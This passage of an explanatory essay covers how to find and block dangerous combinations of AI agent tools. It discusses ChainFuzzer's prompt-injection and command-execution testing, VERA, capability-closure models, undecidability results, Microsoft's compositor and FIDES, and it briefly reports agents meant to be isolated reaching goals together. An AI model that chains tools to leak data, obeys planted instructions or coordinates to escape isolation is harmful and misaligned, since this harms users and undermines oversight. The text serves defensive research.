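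Matching outputs to inputs also produces many chains that make little sense, because so many tools take and return plain text. For example, a tool that summarises documents could feed one that creates a database index, but few tasks would need that. A language model discards any chain that doesn't look like a coherent way to do a realistic task. This left 2,388 candidate chains, about 119 per application. In a sample of 200, the chains had 3.7 links on average, which means four or five tools if each chain is a simple line. Fifty tools can form about 254 million sequences of five different tools, so the search avoids a great deal of work.

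ChainFuzzer next checks that the agent can follow each chain. A language model writes a request that asks for the steps in order. If the agent skips a step or passes on the wrong file name, ChainFuzzer compares what happened with the intended chain and corrects the request. It accepts the request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row, which the agent did for 2,213 of the chains. Finally, ChainFuzzer puts a harmful test input into the user's request or into material that a tool reads, and checks whether the input takes effect at the sink.

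### Results from the 20 applications

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. When Wu and colleagues switched off the search for chains, the program found only 63. A developer who tested each tool separately would therefore have missed most of the vulnerabilities. The whole run took 68 hours, or 3.4 hours per application. One reviewer would need about a year and a half to check the triples in a single application of that size.

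The table divides the vulnerabilities by the kind of sink and by where the harmful input came from.

| What happens at the sink | From the user | From outside material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool runs a system command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| The tool contacts an internal network address | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| The tool runs program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| The tool queries a database | 29 | 16 | 45 |
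| The tool fills in a template that can contain code | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

In 225 cases, the attacker was the user. That is a serious danger for a company that lets strangers use an agent on its servers, but matters much less for someone running an agent on their own computer, who can already run any command there. The other 140 cases began with outside material, such as a web page, and are more like the prompt injections in the GitHub incidents.

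These figures show what the tools allow, but they are weak evidence of how often harm would occur, because the requests spelled out every step and the tests worked around the model's refusals. In SCR-Bench's terms, ChainFuzzer looks for paths that can do harm but does not estimate how likely an agent is to take them. For system commands, it counted a success when the planted text reached the function that runs them, whether or not damage followed.

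Each sink had 12 candidate chains on average, so a developer who narrows what one sink accepts may disable a dozen chains at once. Wu and colleagues suggest, for example, replacing a tool that runs any command with one that runs a fixed command and checks the details the agent fills in. Some of the 302 vulnerabilities therefore stem partly from excessive permissions, since a tool that runs any command is dangerous in many combinations.

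### Precision and missed chains

To check the search results, Wu and colleagues examined every link by hand in ten candidate chains from each application. They confirmed 714 of the 740 links, including every link in 183 of the 200 chains (91.5%).

This figure is the search's precision, the share of proposed chains that were real. It doesn't measure recall, the share of real chains that the search proposed. If the 91.5% precision holds for all 2,388 candidates, about 2,185 of them are real. ChainFuzzer would then have found 87% of the real chains if the applications contain 2,500, but only 11% if they contain 20,000.

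Wu and colleagues did not measure recall. A sample of the program's own proposals can't include chains it missed, so they would have needed applications whose chains were already known, or chains they had planted themselves.

ChainFuzzer probably misses some vulnerabilities because it uses a language model to discard chains that don't make sense. An attacker may want an agent to do something that no sensible task requires, so an odd chain can still be dangerous. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for this and other parts of the search, and expected a stronger model to find more vulnerabilities. But a stronger model might still discard odd chains if its instructions require realistic tasks.

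Finding sinks also requires the tools' source code, which developers have for open-source applications but often lack for tools that run on another company's servers.

The most serious limit is the list of sinks, which covers only the five kinds in the table. An agent that deletes backups or makes a fraudulent payment may never call a listed function. The search would also overlook the leak of a salary file through a file reader and a web client. It would probably identify the web client as a sink because the client sends web requests, but the test for that sink succeeds only if the agent contacts an internal address, so sending the salaries to an outside server would not count. The search might also miss the attack that used Anthropic's Git and file-system servers, since the code that started the attacker's script was in Git itself rather than in either tool.

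A developer could extend the list. To look for leaks, they could treat every outbound channel as a sink and work back to the tools that return private data. Somebody would still have to think of each kind of harm and decide which data are private.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, cover more kinds of harm by starting from published research. Their program, VERA, uses a language model to turn about 800 papers into lists of 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, such as email or banking. Taking one item from each list gives 286,440 combinations. For each pairing of a risk with an attack method, VERA samples ten environments and drops those that lack the necessary resources. A language model then writes a specific goal for each remaining combination. This produced 39,078 goals, of which 1,600 became working tests.

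VERA can therefore test for theft and fraud that ChainFuzzer would overlook. But it doesn't identify the smallest set of tools that makes each harm possible, so a developer might learn that an agent can leak passwords but not which permission to remove. VERA adds a risk to its list only when at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. This keeps out poorly supported risks, but a new kind of harm may not appear on the list until several people have described it.

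### How many conditions a failure needs

Anyone who lists combinations of tools has to choose a maximum size. Fifty tools form about 230,000 sets of four, 2.1 million sets of five and 15.9 million sets of six, so raising the maximum by one tool greatly increases the work.

Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, studied a similar question for ordinary software: how many conditions must hold at once before a program fails? If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that manages scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) presents those results alongside five other data sets. The table gives the percentage of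 failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

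Researchers had planted the errors in the study of TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but the other failures occurred naturally. Tests of every pair of conditions could have caught between 53% and 97% of the failures, depending on the software, and no failure needed more than six conditions. The data are incomplete, because only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail for researchers to count the conditions.

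NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that testing all combinations of four to six conditions can be "effectively exhaustive", though it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. This can take relatively few tests, because each test covers many combinations. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, but 13 well-chosen tests are enough to try every setting of every group of three switches.

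It is harder to save work this way with an agent, because making three tools available in the same test doesn't mean the agent will use them together, in a harmful order and with harmful inputs. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues warned that their approach might be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, although the 2010 guide includes a method for testing sequences.

A failure can also depend on more conditions than tools. The salary leak needs only two tools, but it also needs a planted instruction and a file worth stealing, which makes at least four conditions. The NIST figures therefore don't show that a developer can stop at sets of six tools, or that pairs are enough.

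Most of these failures came to light through ordinary testing and use, which can miss failures that an attacker could cause deliberately. If a failure needs six unrelated conditions, each of which holds once in a hundred runs, ordinary use would produce it about once in a trillion runs. It would probably never appear in an error report, but an attacker who knows about it can try to bring about all six conditions at once.

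Some evidence suggests that attackers rarely need to go that far. Kuhn and colleagues also looked at 3,045 published denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. One condition was enough for 93% of them, and 99% needed no more than two. But this record includes only vulnerabilities that people found and reported, and they probably found the easy ones first. Kuhn and colleagues noted that as developers remove failures, those that remain may require more variables to interact. An attacker facing a well-tested agent would have to search for these harder failures.

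Some failures depend on indirect factors as well as the program's inputs. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, found signs that such failures take more conditions to trigger. Tests can find these failures reliably only if the indirect factors are present. For an agent, one such factor might be a memory from last week's conversation, which a test in a fresh session would leave out.

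### Card players' databases and search programs

Magic players deliberately look for powerful combinations, so their records give some idea of what a determined search can find. Commander Spellbook, a public database of combos, began in February 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord and had about 1,000 combos by May. Its founder wrote that many people had tried to build such a database over the previous decade but failed, largely because one person had to approve and update everything. The founder enlisted the community instead.

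By one count, Commander Spellbook has 27,120 combos in 72,209 variants. Coover's *The 10 Most Popular Commander Combos, Ranked* puts the total above 100,000. The developers use a program to generate variants, presumably by swapping in cards that do the same job. The table sorts the 72,209 variants by size.

| Cards needed | Variants | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,455 | 5% |
| 3 | 31,795 | 49% |
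| 4 | 30,867 | 92% |
| 5 | 6,045 | 99.9% |
| 6 or more | 47 | 100% |

A search limited to pairs would find only 5% of these variants, although pairs of conditions account for most of the failures in the NIST data. The difference arises partly because the database counts each substitution as a separate variant, and a combo of four cards has more places to substitute a card than a combo of two. But people who search hard evidently find a great many combinations of three or four parts.

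Magic players also have a reason to prefer small combos, since they normally have to draw every card, while an attacker has all of an agent's tools available from the start. Longer chains are still less reliable, because the agent can go wrong at each step. In ChainFuzzer's sample, agents completed the intended chain only 27% of the time before the program corrected the requests.

Nerd Leagues' Combo Finder uses the database to show which known combos a player's list of cards completes and which are one card short. The near misses would be especially useful for agents. A user whose agent has a file reader could learn, before installing a web client, that it would complete a dangerous combination.

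A database helps only with combinations that somebody has already found or that a program can derive from them. In the mid-2010s, Adam Martinek's *Searching for hamiltonian cycles in magic the gathering* proposed a program to find new ones. Martinek thought Wizards of the Coast should be able to test for combos that loop. Because there were about 15,000 cards, Martinek planned to search their distinct effects rather than the cards themselves. If one ability makes a creature die and another takes effect whenever a creature dies, the program would link them, then look for a series of links that returns to its starting point. ChainFuzzer matches outputs to inputs in a similar way, except that a loop needs no sink.

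Another user objected that no program can decide in every case whether a position in Magic will loop forever. Martinek replied that his program would stop at a set depth and wasn't meant to find every loop. That was a reasonable answer, but the project stalled on getting a computer to parse the text on the cards. A function meant to remove unimportant words also removed some that the program needed.

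MTG Combo Explorer, a more recent tool, applies fixed rules to the cards' official text and proposes combos that may be new. It lists them separately from the verified combos in Commander Spellbook and shows which of each combo's requirements it could confirm. A tool that searches for dangerous combinations of permissions could usefully do the same, since a reviewer needs to know whether the program has run a chain successfully or only matched descriptions.

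### "Break the card" days

The testers who missed the combination of Felidar Guardian and Saheeli Rai could have found it without a database or a search program. MTGGoldfish proposed "Break the Card" days, when testers would use a list of every card in Standard to look for the most damaging use of a single card. The site's writer expected most reasonably competent players to find Saheeli fairly quickly if they started from the Guardian. The plan would take a few days out of six months of testing and need no extra staff.

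The difficulty is choosing the cards. In *The Nadu Situation*, his response to criticism of that card, Rosewater explained that testers take "calculated gambles" and try what seems most likely to cause problems. One team picks the cards that might matter in competitive play, and another considers what casual players could do with the rest. If Wizards chose the cards for these special days the same way, it might pass over an unremarkable card like the Guardian.

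An agent's developer has fewer parts to consider and could hold such a session for every new tool. A tester would get the new tool and a list of the 49 already installed, and try to do as much harm as possible with them. The tester could start with pairs and extend any promising one into a longer chain. A person can see that sending salaries to a stranger is harmful without the list of sinks that ChainFuzzer needs. The harmful actions the tester finds could then become new sinks for a program to search from.

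## What can be proved about predicting combinations

Searches like ChainFuzzer's can find dangerous combinations, but they can't show that none are left, as a proof could. A computer can check for dangerous combinations in a fraction of a second if the agent has a fixed list of permissions and its developer knows every rule by which they combine. But no method gives the right answer every time if the agent can write and run any program.

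### A model with three points

In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), Cosimo Spera calls each thing an agent can do a capability. Each rule specifies a set of capabilities and a further capability that an agent gains once it has the whole set. The developer marks any capability that is itself harmful as forbidden.

The smallest example has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*, which is forbidden. *u*₁ could be reading private files, *u*₂ sending data to any web address, and *f* leaking a private file.

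The closure of a set is everything an agent can reach from it by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | *u*₁ | Yes |
| *u*₂ | *u*₂ | Yes |
| *u*₁ and *u*₂ | *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f* | No |

Two safe sets of permissions can therefore have an unsafe union. This can happen only if some rule has two or more prerequisites. If every rule had just one, an agent could reach nothing from the union that it couldn't also reach from one of the two sets alone.

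The core result is old, as Spera concedes. Logicians have long studied rules of this form, called Horn clauses, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions. The follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the model is equivalent to a simple version of Datalog, a database query language. Developers can therefore use database methods to update a closure after a small change instead of recalculating it. The three-point example is still a useful warning to anyone who approves components separately, because checking each component more carefully would not fix the problem.

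Spera checks several agents by pooling their capabilities and treating them as one agent. This is sensible even for agents that are supposed to be separate, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

### Calculating a closure

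The attack on Anthropic's Git and file-system servers makes a longer example. In simplified form, it needs three rules:

- Creating repositories, adding files to them and writing files together let an agent run programs.
- Running programs gives it an outbound channel.
- Private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel together allow data theft, which is forbidden.

For each rule, a program counts the prerequisites the agent still lacks. Each time the agent gains a capability, the program lowers the count for every rule that needs it. When a count reaches zero, the program adds that rule's result to the agent's capabilities. An agent that has both servers and reads strangers' text meets the first rule's prerequisites from the start. It can then run programs, which gives it an outbound channel, and the third rule makes theft possible. If either server is missing, the first rule never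 applies and the closure stays safe.

For *n* capabilities and *m* rules with at most *k* prerequisites each, the work is roughly proportional to *n* + *mk*. With 50 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three prerequisites, that is about 3,000 steps. The program can determine whether the agent is safe without checking all 19,600 triples of capabilities.

### Easy questions and hard ones

A program can also quickly check whether a set is a minimal unsafe set. It first checks that the closure of the whole set contains something forbidden, then checks that leaving out any single member makes the closure safe. It can ignore smaller subsets because, in this model, removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe. A set of six therefore takes seven closures. Spera claims in both papers that this problem is coNP-complete, a label for problems with no known fast method. If that were right,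 this procedure would prove that P equals NP and so settle a long-standing open question in computer science.

Finding the smallest set of permissions that allows a harm is hard. If the harm requires many conditions and each tool meets some of them, choosing the fewest tools that meet every condition is the minimum hitting set problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. The construction in Spera's mistaken proof shows the connection between the two problems.

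There can be too many minimal unsafe sets to list in practice. Suppose a harm has ten conditions, and an agent has five different tools that can meet each one. Then 51 rules describe all 50 tools and the harm, but the agent has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, minimal unsafe sets. Spera suggests listing these sets in advance and checking each group of agents against the list. That seems unnecessary for deciding whether a group is safe, since computing a single closure is enough. The list would be more useful to a developer deciding which permission to remove.

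A developer with 50 tools could also check only sets of up to six tools. There are about 18.3 million such sets, and checking them all at 3,000 steps each would take about 55 billion steps, or about a minute on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A lack of computing power therefore does not prevent developers from predicting most combinations.

### The rules that nobody has written down

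The main obstacle is writing a complete list of rules. If a developer leaves one out, the program may classify a dangerous set of permissions as safe, because a safe verdict means only that the known rules don't lead to harm. When the program classifies a set as unsafe, it also gives a sequence of rules that a reviewer can check step by step.

In the Git example, Cyata's researchers had to discover the first rule. The testers of Felidar Guardian were also missing a rule, namely that Saheeli Rai and the Guardian together produce unlimited attackers. If they had known it, they would not have needed to calculate anything.

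Spera suggests learning rules from records of what agents have done. According to the paper's summary, this takes on the order of *n*²ᵏ/ε records, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *k* is the number of prerequisites in a rule, and ε is the error a developer will tolerate. For 50 capabilities and rules with two prerequisites, *n*²ᵏ is 6.25 million. The paper later describes the number of records needed as an open problem. A program also can't learn from ordinary records that two permissions allow a theft unless the theft has happened or someone has staged it in a test.

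Spera has some evidence that joint rules are common. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, 383 (42.6%) contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities together. These were ordinary dependencies rather than dangers. In Spera's example, an agent has to book both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary for a trip to Paris. The result suggests that a map with only single arrows between capabilities would misrepresent those 383 tasks, but it doesn't show how many tasks were unsafe.

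Even as a measure of ordinary dependencies, the 42.6% figure needs confirmation. A program labelled the ToolBench records, and two people checked only a tenth of them. Spera planned to repeat the work on two more benchmarks but had no results yet. The follow-up also attributes the figure to sessions in a "12-capability Telco deployment", which conflicts with the first paper's attribution to public benchmarks.

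The model can also be too strict because it assumes that an agent never loses a capability. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent may read strangers' web pages and then give up its outbound channel before it opens private files. A closure computed from every capability the agent had during the session would include a leak of those files, even though the agent never had all three capabilities at once.

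### Spera's claim about diminishing returns

Spera also claims that capabilities bring diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Under this property, adding a capability to a set never brings in more new capabilities than adding it to any of that set's subsets. The three-point example contradicts the claim. Giving *u*₂ to an agent that starts with nothing adds only *u*₂, but giving it to an agent that already has *u*₁ adds both *u*₂ and *f*. The proof applies a theorem about rank functions to the number of capabilities in a closure, which isn't generally submodular.

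The claim matters because Spera uses it to justify a greedy method, which repeatedly picks whichever capability adds the most at that moment. With diminishing returns, a known theorem guarantees that the method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Without them, it can do far worse. Suppose a developer may add two capabilities:

- *a* and *b* each add only themselves, but together they give 100 more.
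- *c* and *d* each give one more capability besides themselves.

The greedy method picks *c* and *d*, for a total gain of 4. The best choice is *a* and *b*, for a gain of 102. The greedy method therefore achieves about 4% of the best possible gain, and a larger reward for the pair *a* and *b* would make that percentage smaller.

Spera's guarantee is about acquiring useful capabilities. The method works well when an agent already has one half of a pair, because the other half then adds a lot, but it can overlook a pair when the agent has neither half, since neither looks important alone. A reviewer who looked for danger in the same way could miss dangerous pairs for the same reason.

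Spera's related claim that every safe addition to an agent is on a list of capabilities that would complete a rule missing only one prerequisite has the same weakness. In the three-point example, an agent that starts with nothing can safely gain *u*₁, but the list is empty because the only rule still lacks two prerequisites. The list is useful for finding near misses, like those Nerd Leagues' Combo Finder shows to card players, but it doesn't include everything a developer can safely add.

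### The 1976 theorem on access control

Calculating a closure is easy partly because the list of capabilities is fixed. But many real systems let users create new files, programs and accounts, then pass on rights to them. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether anyone could predict where those rights might end up.

The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists rights, such as reading or owning a file. Commands change the table if it already contains certain rights. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

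Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every system. They showed that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The imitation works as follows:

1. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and ownership links each square to the next.
2. One right in the row records the symbol written on that square. Another marks the machine's position and internal state.
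3. Commands change these rights just as the machine would change its tape. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row.
4. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever finish. An algorithm that could predict every leak could also do this, so it can't exist. Harrison and colleagues added that even for some single systems, no algorithm can predict leaks from every possible starting table.

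The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared it with a result about programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can choose grammars that pass a test guaranteeing they are unambiguous. They thought people verifying operating systems should not be discouraged, but would have to consider restricted or individual cases.

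The restrictions remove something the imitation needs. A command limited to one operation cannot both create a row and link it to the tape. With this restriction, Harrison and colleagues could put an upper limit on the length of the shortest leak, so an algorithm could check every possibility up to that length. They didn't think this case was very realistic, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about how hard this restricted case is.

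If commands cannot create anything, the table has a fixed size and the question becomes decidable, but answering it can still be extremely slow. A table with 10 rows, 60 columns and four possible rights has 2,400 yes-or-no entries, and so 2²⁴⁰⁰ possible states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

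Other restrictions make the question easy. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, three other researchers published a system in 1976 whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. The question is easy in Spera's model for similar reasons. The model has a fixed number of capabilities, and its rules only add capabilities to the closure, so with 50 capabilities the closure can grow at most 50 times.

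### Agents that can run any program

An agent that can run code is closer to the general case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that asks a computer to run one program and, if that program finishes, to run a second, dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires knowing whether the first program ever finishes, which no method can determine in every case.

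A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if one of them is an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives as text. Every request then goes to an approved tool, even when the code it contains is dangerous. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no automatic filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and allow all the others. A filter can still be safe if it blocks some of the others too, which may be acceptable for some agents.

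Real agents have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable if developers limit the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools, as long as a program can recognise a dangerous request. All three limits are necessary, and the problem is PSPACE-complete even with them.

*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in AI agents, applies the same kind of proof to fixed permissions. It considers an agent instructed to simulate a Turing machine and delete a computer's files if the machine stops. No algorithm can predict for every such agent whether it will break a rule against deleting files. But this limit applies to predicting what an agent will try to do. If the agent has no way to delete files, its developer doesn't need to know whether it will try, so rules that restrict the system can work where prediction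 fails.

Watching an agent has limits too. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) compares two hypothetical agents, one whose output depends on a secret and one whose output doesn't. Both can produce the same output, so a monitor that sees it only once can't always detect whether the secret has leaked. For example, an agent might suggest meeting on Tuesday because it read a confidential calendar, or because it picked a day at random. Distinguishing the two would require running the agent again with a different calendar.

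### A computer made of Magic cards

Magic can also imitate a Turing machine. In *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built one from cards that are legal in the Legacy format. Each creature is one square of the tape. Its type, such as Elf or Giant, represents the symbol on that square, and its size represents the square's distance from the machine's current position.

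At each step, a card called Infest shrinks every creature and kills the one at the current position. Another card creates a replacement whose type represents the new symbol. Other cards then adjust the sizes of the remaining creatures, which moves the machine along the tape. Once the board is set up, neither player has any choices. The first player wins if the machine stops, and the game is a draw if it runs forever.

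No algorithm can therefore predict the result from every possible Magic board, even when the players have no decisions to make. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) goes further by having the players choose numbers before the machine searches for the solution to an equation. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) reports that a card game from Riot Games is also Turing complete.

These results don't excuse the testers who missed Felidar Guardian. Churchill and colleagues' proof used a carefully arranged board and a number of creatures that could grow without limit, and their theorem covers every board that players could build this way. Checking whether two particular cards form a short loop is much easier. Going through the steps once with the Guardian and Saheeli is enough to see that the player can repeat them without using up any resources.

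The theorem confirms the objection to Adam Martinek's combo search, but a search that stops at a set depth can still be useful. Anyone can verify a winning sequence the program finds by playing it out, though finding nothing within, say, a hundred actions doesn't rule out a longer combo.

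## Blocking tool combinations before an agent starts

A developer can forbid whole classes of dangerous combinations by rule instead of searching for them. In July 2026, Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a program for this, which they call a compositor. It reads a policy attached to each tool an agent requests, merges the policies, and blocks the session from starting if the result breaks a rule.

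### One policy for each tool

Each policy has six parts. The table shows how Schneider and colleagues filled them in for a file reader and a web client.

| Part of the policy | File reader | Web client |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive data it handles | Confidential | Public |
| Where it sends data | Inside the organisation only | Outside |
| Ban on sending its data outside | No | No |
| Security controls | Access (restrict), information flow (deny) | Network boundary (deny), secure transmission (restrict) |
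| Network zones where it may run | None listed, so any | None listed, so any |
| Longest session | 48 hours | 48 hours |

Data can be public, internal, confidential or restricted, from least to most sensitive. The controls come from a standard NIST catalogue, and a policy can set each one to allow, restrict or deny. A network zone is a section of an organisation's network, such as the part that faces the internet.

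Before a session, the compositor takes four steps:

1. It looks for policies that contradict each other outright, such as one that bans sending data outside and one that lets a tool work on the public internet.
2. For each control, it takes the strictest setting in any tool's policy. A single "deny" outweighs any number of "allows".
3. It merges the rules about data. The session takes the highest sensitivity level of any tool, any ban on sending data outside, and only the zones that all the tools share. The compositor rejects tools with no zone in common. It also rejects any set with an outbound tool if the session has such a ban or is at least confidential.
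4. It compares the results of steps 2 and 3. It rejects the tools if the session handles anything above public data, includes an outbound tool, and has a "deny" on a control that governs data leaving the organisation.

The file reader makes the session confidential and the web client sends data outside, so step 3 rejects the pair even if nobody thought of the salary leak. A developer with 50 tools writes 50 policies instead of judging 19,600 sets of three. Adding a tool can never loosen the merged policy, because each merge keeps the strictest value.

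The compositor runs in clearance mode by default, so step 3 also requires every tool to have approval for the session's highest sensitivity level. Taint mode drops that condition, so a planning tool approved only for internal data may work with confidential data, and its output stays confidential. Even in taint mode, the web client can't join the file reader.

### Three tools that pass in pairs

Suppose a scheduler may run in network zones A and B, a database tool in B and C, and a report writer in A and C.

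| Tools | Zones in common |
|---|---|
| Scheduler and database tool | B |
| Database tool and report writer | C |
| Scheduler and report writer | A |
| All three | None |

Every pair passes, but the compositor rejects the three together because no zone permits them all. Checking only pairs would miss this conflict, so the compositor merges the policies of the whole set.

Schneider and colleagues say that only zones can cause such a failure, but step 4 can also cause one in taint mode. For example, a planning tool might handle internal data, a messaging tool might send public data outside, and a logging tool might keep public data inside but be the only one with a "deny" on data leaving. Together the three tools meet all three conditions in step 4, but no two of them do.

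### How much the compositor forbids

Schneider and colleagues wrote 16 policies for 32 tools, 22 of them modelled on a working coding agent. They ran every pair and triple of policies through the compositor.

| Mode | Pairs blocked, out of 120 | Triples blocked, out of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 95 (79.2%) | 535 (95.5%) |
| Taint | 51 (42.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

Every blocked triple contains a blocked pair, so neither kind of three-tool failure occurred, and checking pairs would have been enough for this catalogue. In taint mode, for instance, 12 policies keep data inside the organisation and three handle public data, and policies within the same group can combine. The group of 12 makes 220 triples and the group of three makes one, which accounts for all 221 triples that the compositor allowed. The remaining policy, for sending email, can't combine with any other in either mode.

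The percentages count every combination the compositor forbids, whether or not it would have done harm. No agent carried out tasks in this test, and a catalogue with more tools at the same sensitivity level would have produced lower figures. The 51 pairs blocked in taint mode include the file reader with the web client, which is a real danger, but also a scheduler with a tool for posting Slack messages, a pair that might only send reminders. A coding agent under these policies could not both read a project's files and look up an error message on the web. In clearance mode, it could not both read the files and keep a to-do list, because file reading is classed as confidential and planning only as internal.

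Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that people can notice a wrongly blocked session and refine the policy, but can't take back a leaked file. That is a good argument as long as people leave the rules on, but Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, expect users to disable blanket restrictions quickly. In their example, a user asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from an older one, then asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, so the agent publishes the key, which they found Claude 4.5 Haiku could do. Copying a file and then publishing a project is usually harmless, and a rule against it would also block the harmless cases.

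Schneider and colleagues also suggest splitting a long job into shorter sessions with fewer tools. This is safe only if the data keeps its sensitivity label between sessions. The compositor accepts a starting sensitivity level for this purpose, but it defaults to "public". With that default, a session could send out a salary summary that an earlier session had saved.

The scheme fails if a tool is labelled wrongly. The test catalogue labels the tool that runs shell commands as keeping data inside the organisation, so taint mode allows an agent to have both that tool and the file reader. On an ordinary computer, a shell command can send a file to any address, so the label is correct only if something else, such as a firewall, blocks the connection.

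Under the proposal, each tool's developer writes its policy, but a central security team sets minimum levels because developers tend to want the most permissive policy that lets their tool run. Developers can also describe a tool wrongly by accident. Adam and colleagues give the example of a file-writing tool whose description omits that it also sends the size of each write to a metrics service. They propose using a program to work out a tool's effects from its code. That should make labels more reliable, at least where the code is available.

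### Checking the data as well as the tools

During a session, the compositor also looks up the label of each document or record as the agent opens it. The session takes on the highest sensitivity level opened so far, and once the agent opens anything that may not be sent outside, that ban applies to the rest of the session. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries salaries, which carry such a ban. When the agent tries to upload something to the cloud, the compositor ends the session.

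With the labels in the test catalogue, that agent would never have started, because its database tool is labelled confidential and its upload tool sends data outside. The later check therefore matters mainly when a tool's label is too low, as when a file reader approved for public documents opens the salary file. On its own, the later check would be much less restrictive, because an agent could have both tools and would lose the use of one only after opening something sensitive.

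Information-flow control is similar but uses more detailed labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether an outsider could have tampered with the data, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent derives something from several sources, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

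Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Alex is the only person who may read both emails, so once the agent has read them, it can't send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply. The agent has the same tools in both cases, so no rule about tools could block the reply in one case and allow it in the other.

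FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, to go to a colleague:

1. The web client fetches the page. FIDES stores the text as untrusted and gives the planning model only a placeholder, which is a name that stands for the text.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever the placeholder stands for. FIDES stores the summary under a second placeholder.
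3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second placeholder.
4. FIDES allows the call, because the planning model chose it without reading any untrusted text.

Text planted in the page can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the planning model open the salary file. The planning model can read the page itself if it needs to, but FIDES then treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks any that would have serious effects.

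### What FIDES and CaMeL cost in useful work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o, 21 times with the placeholders but no rules, and never with the rules on. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

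| Setting | Unprotected agent | Labels and rules, no placeholders | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often confused the placeholders. With o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably do better still. Other failures were deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES can't distinguish from a prompt injection.

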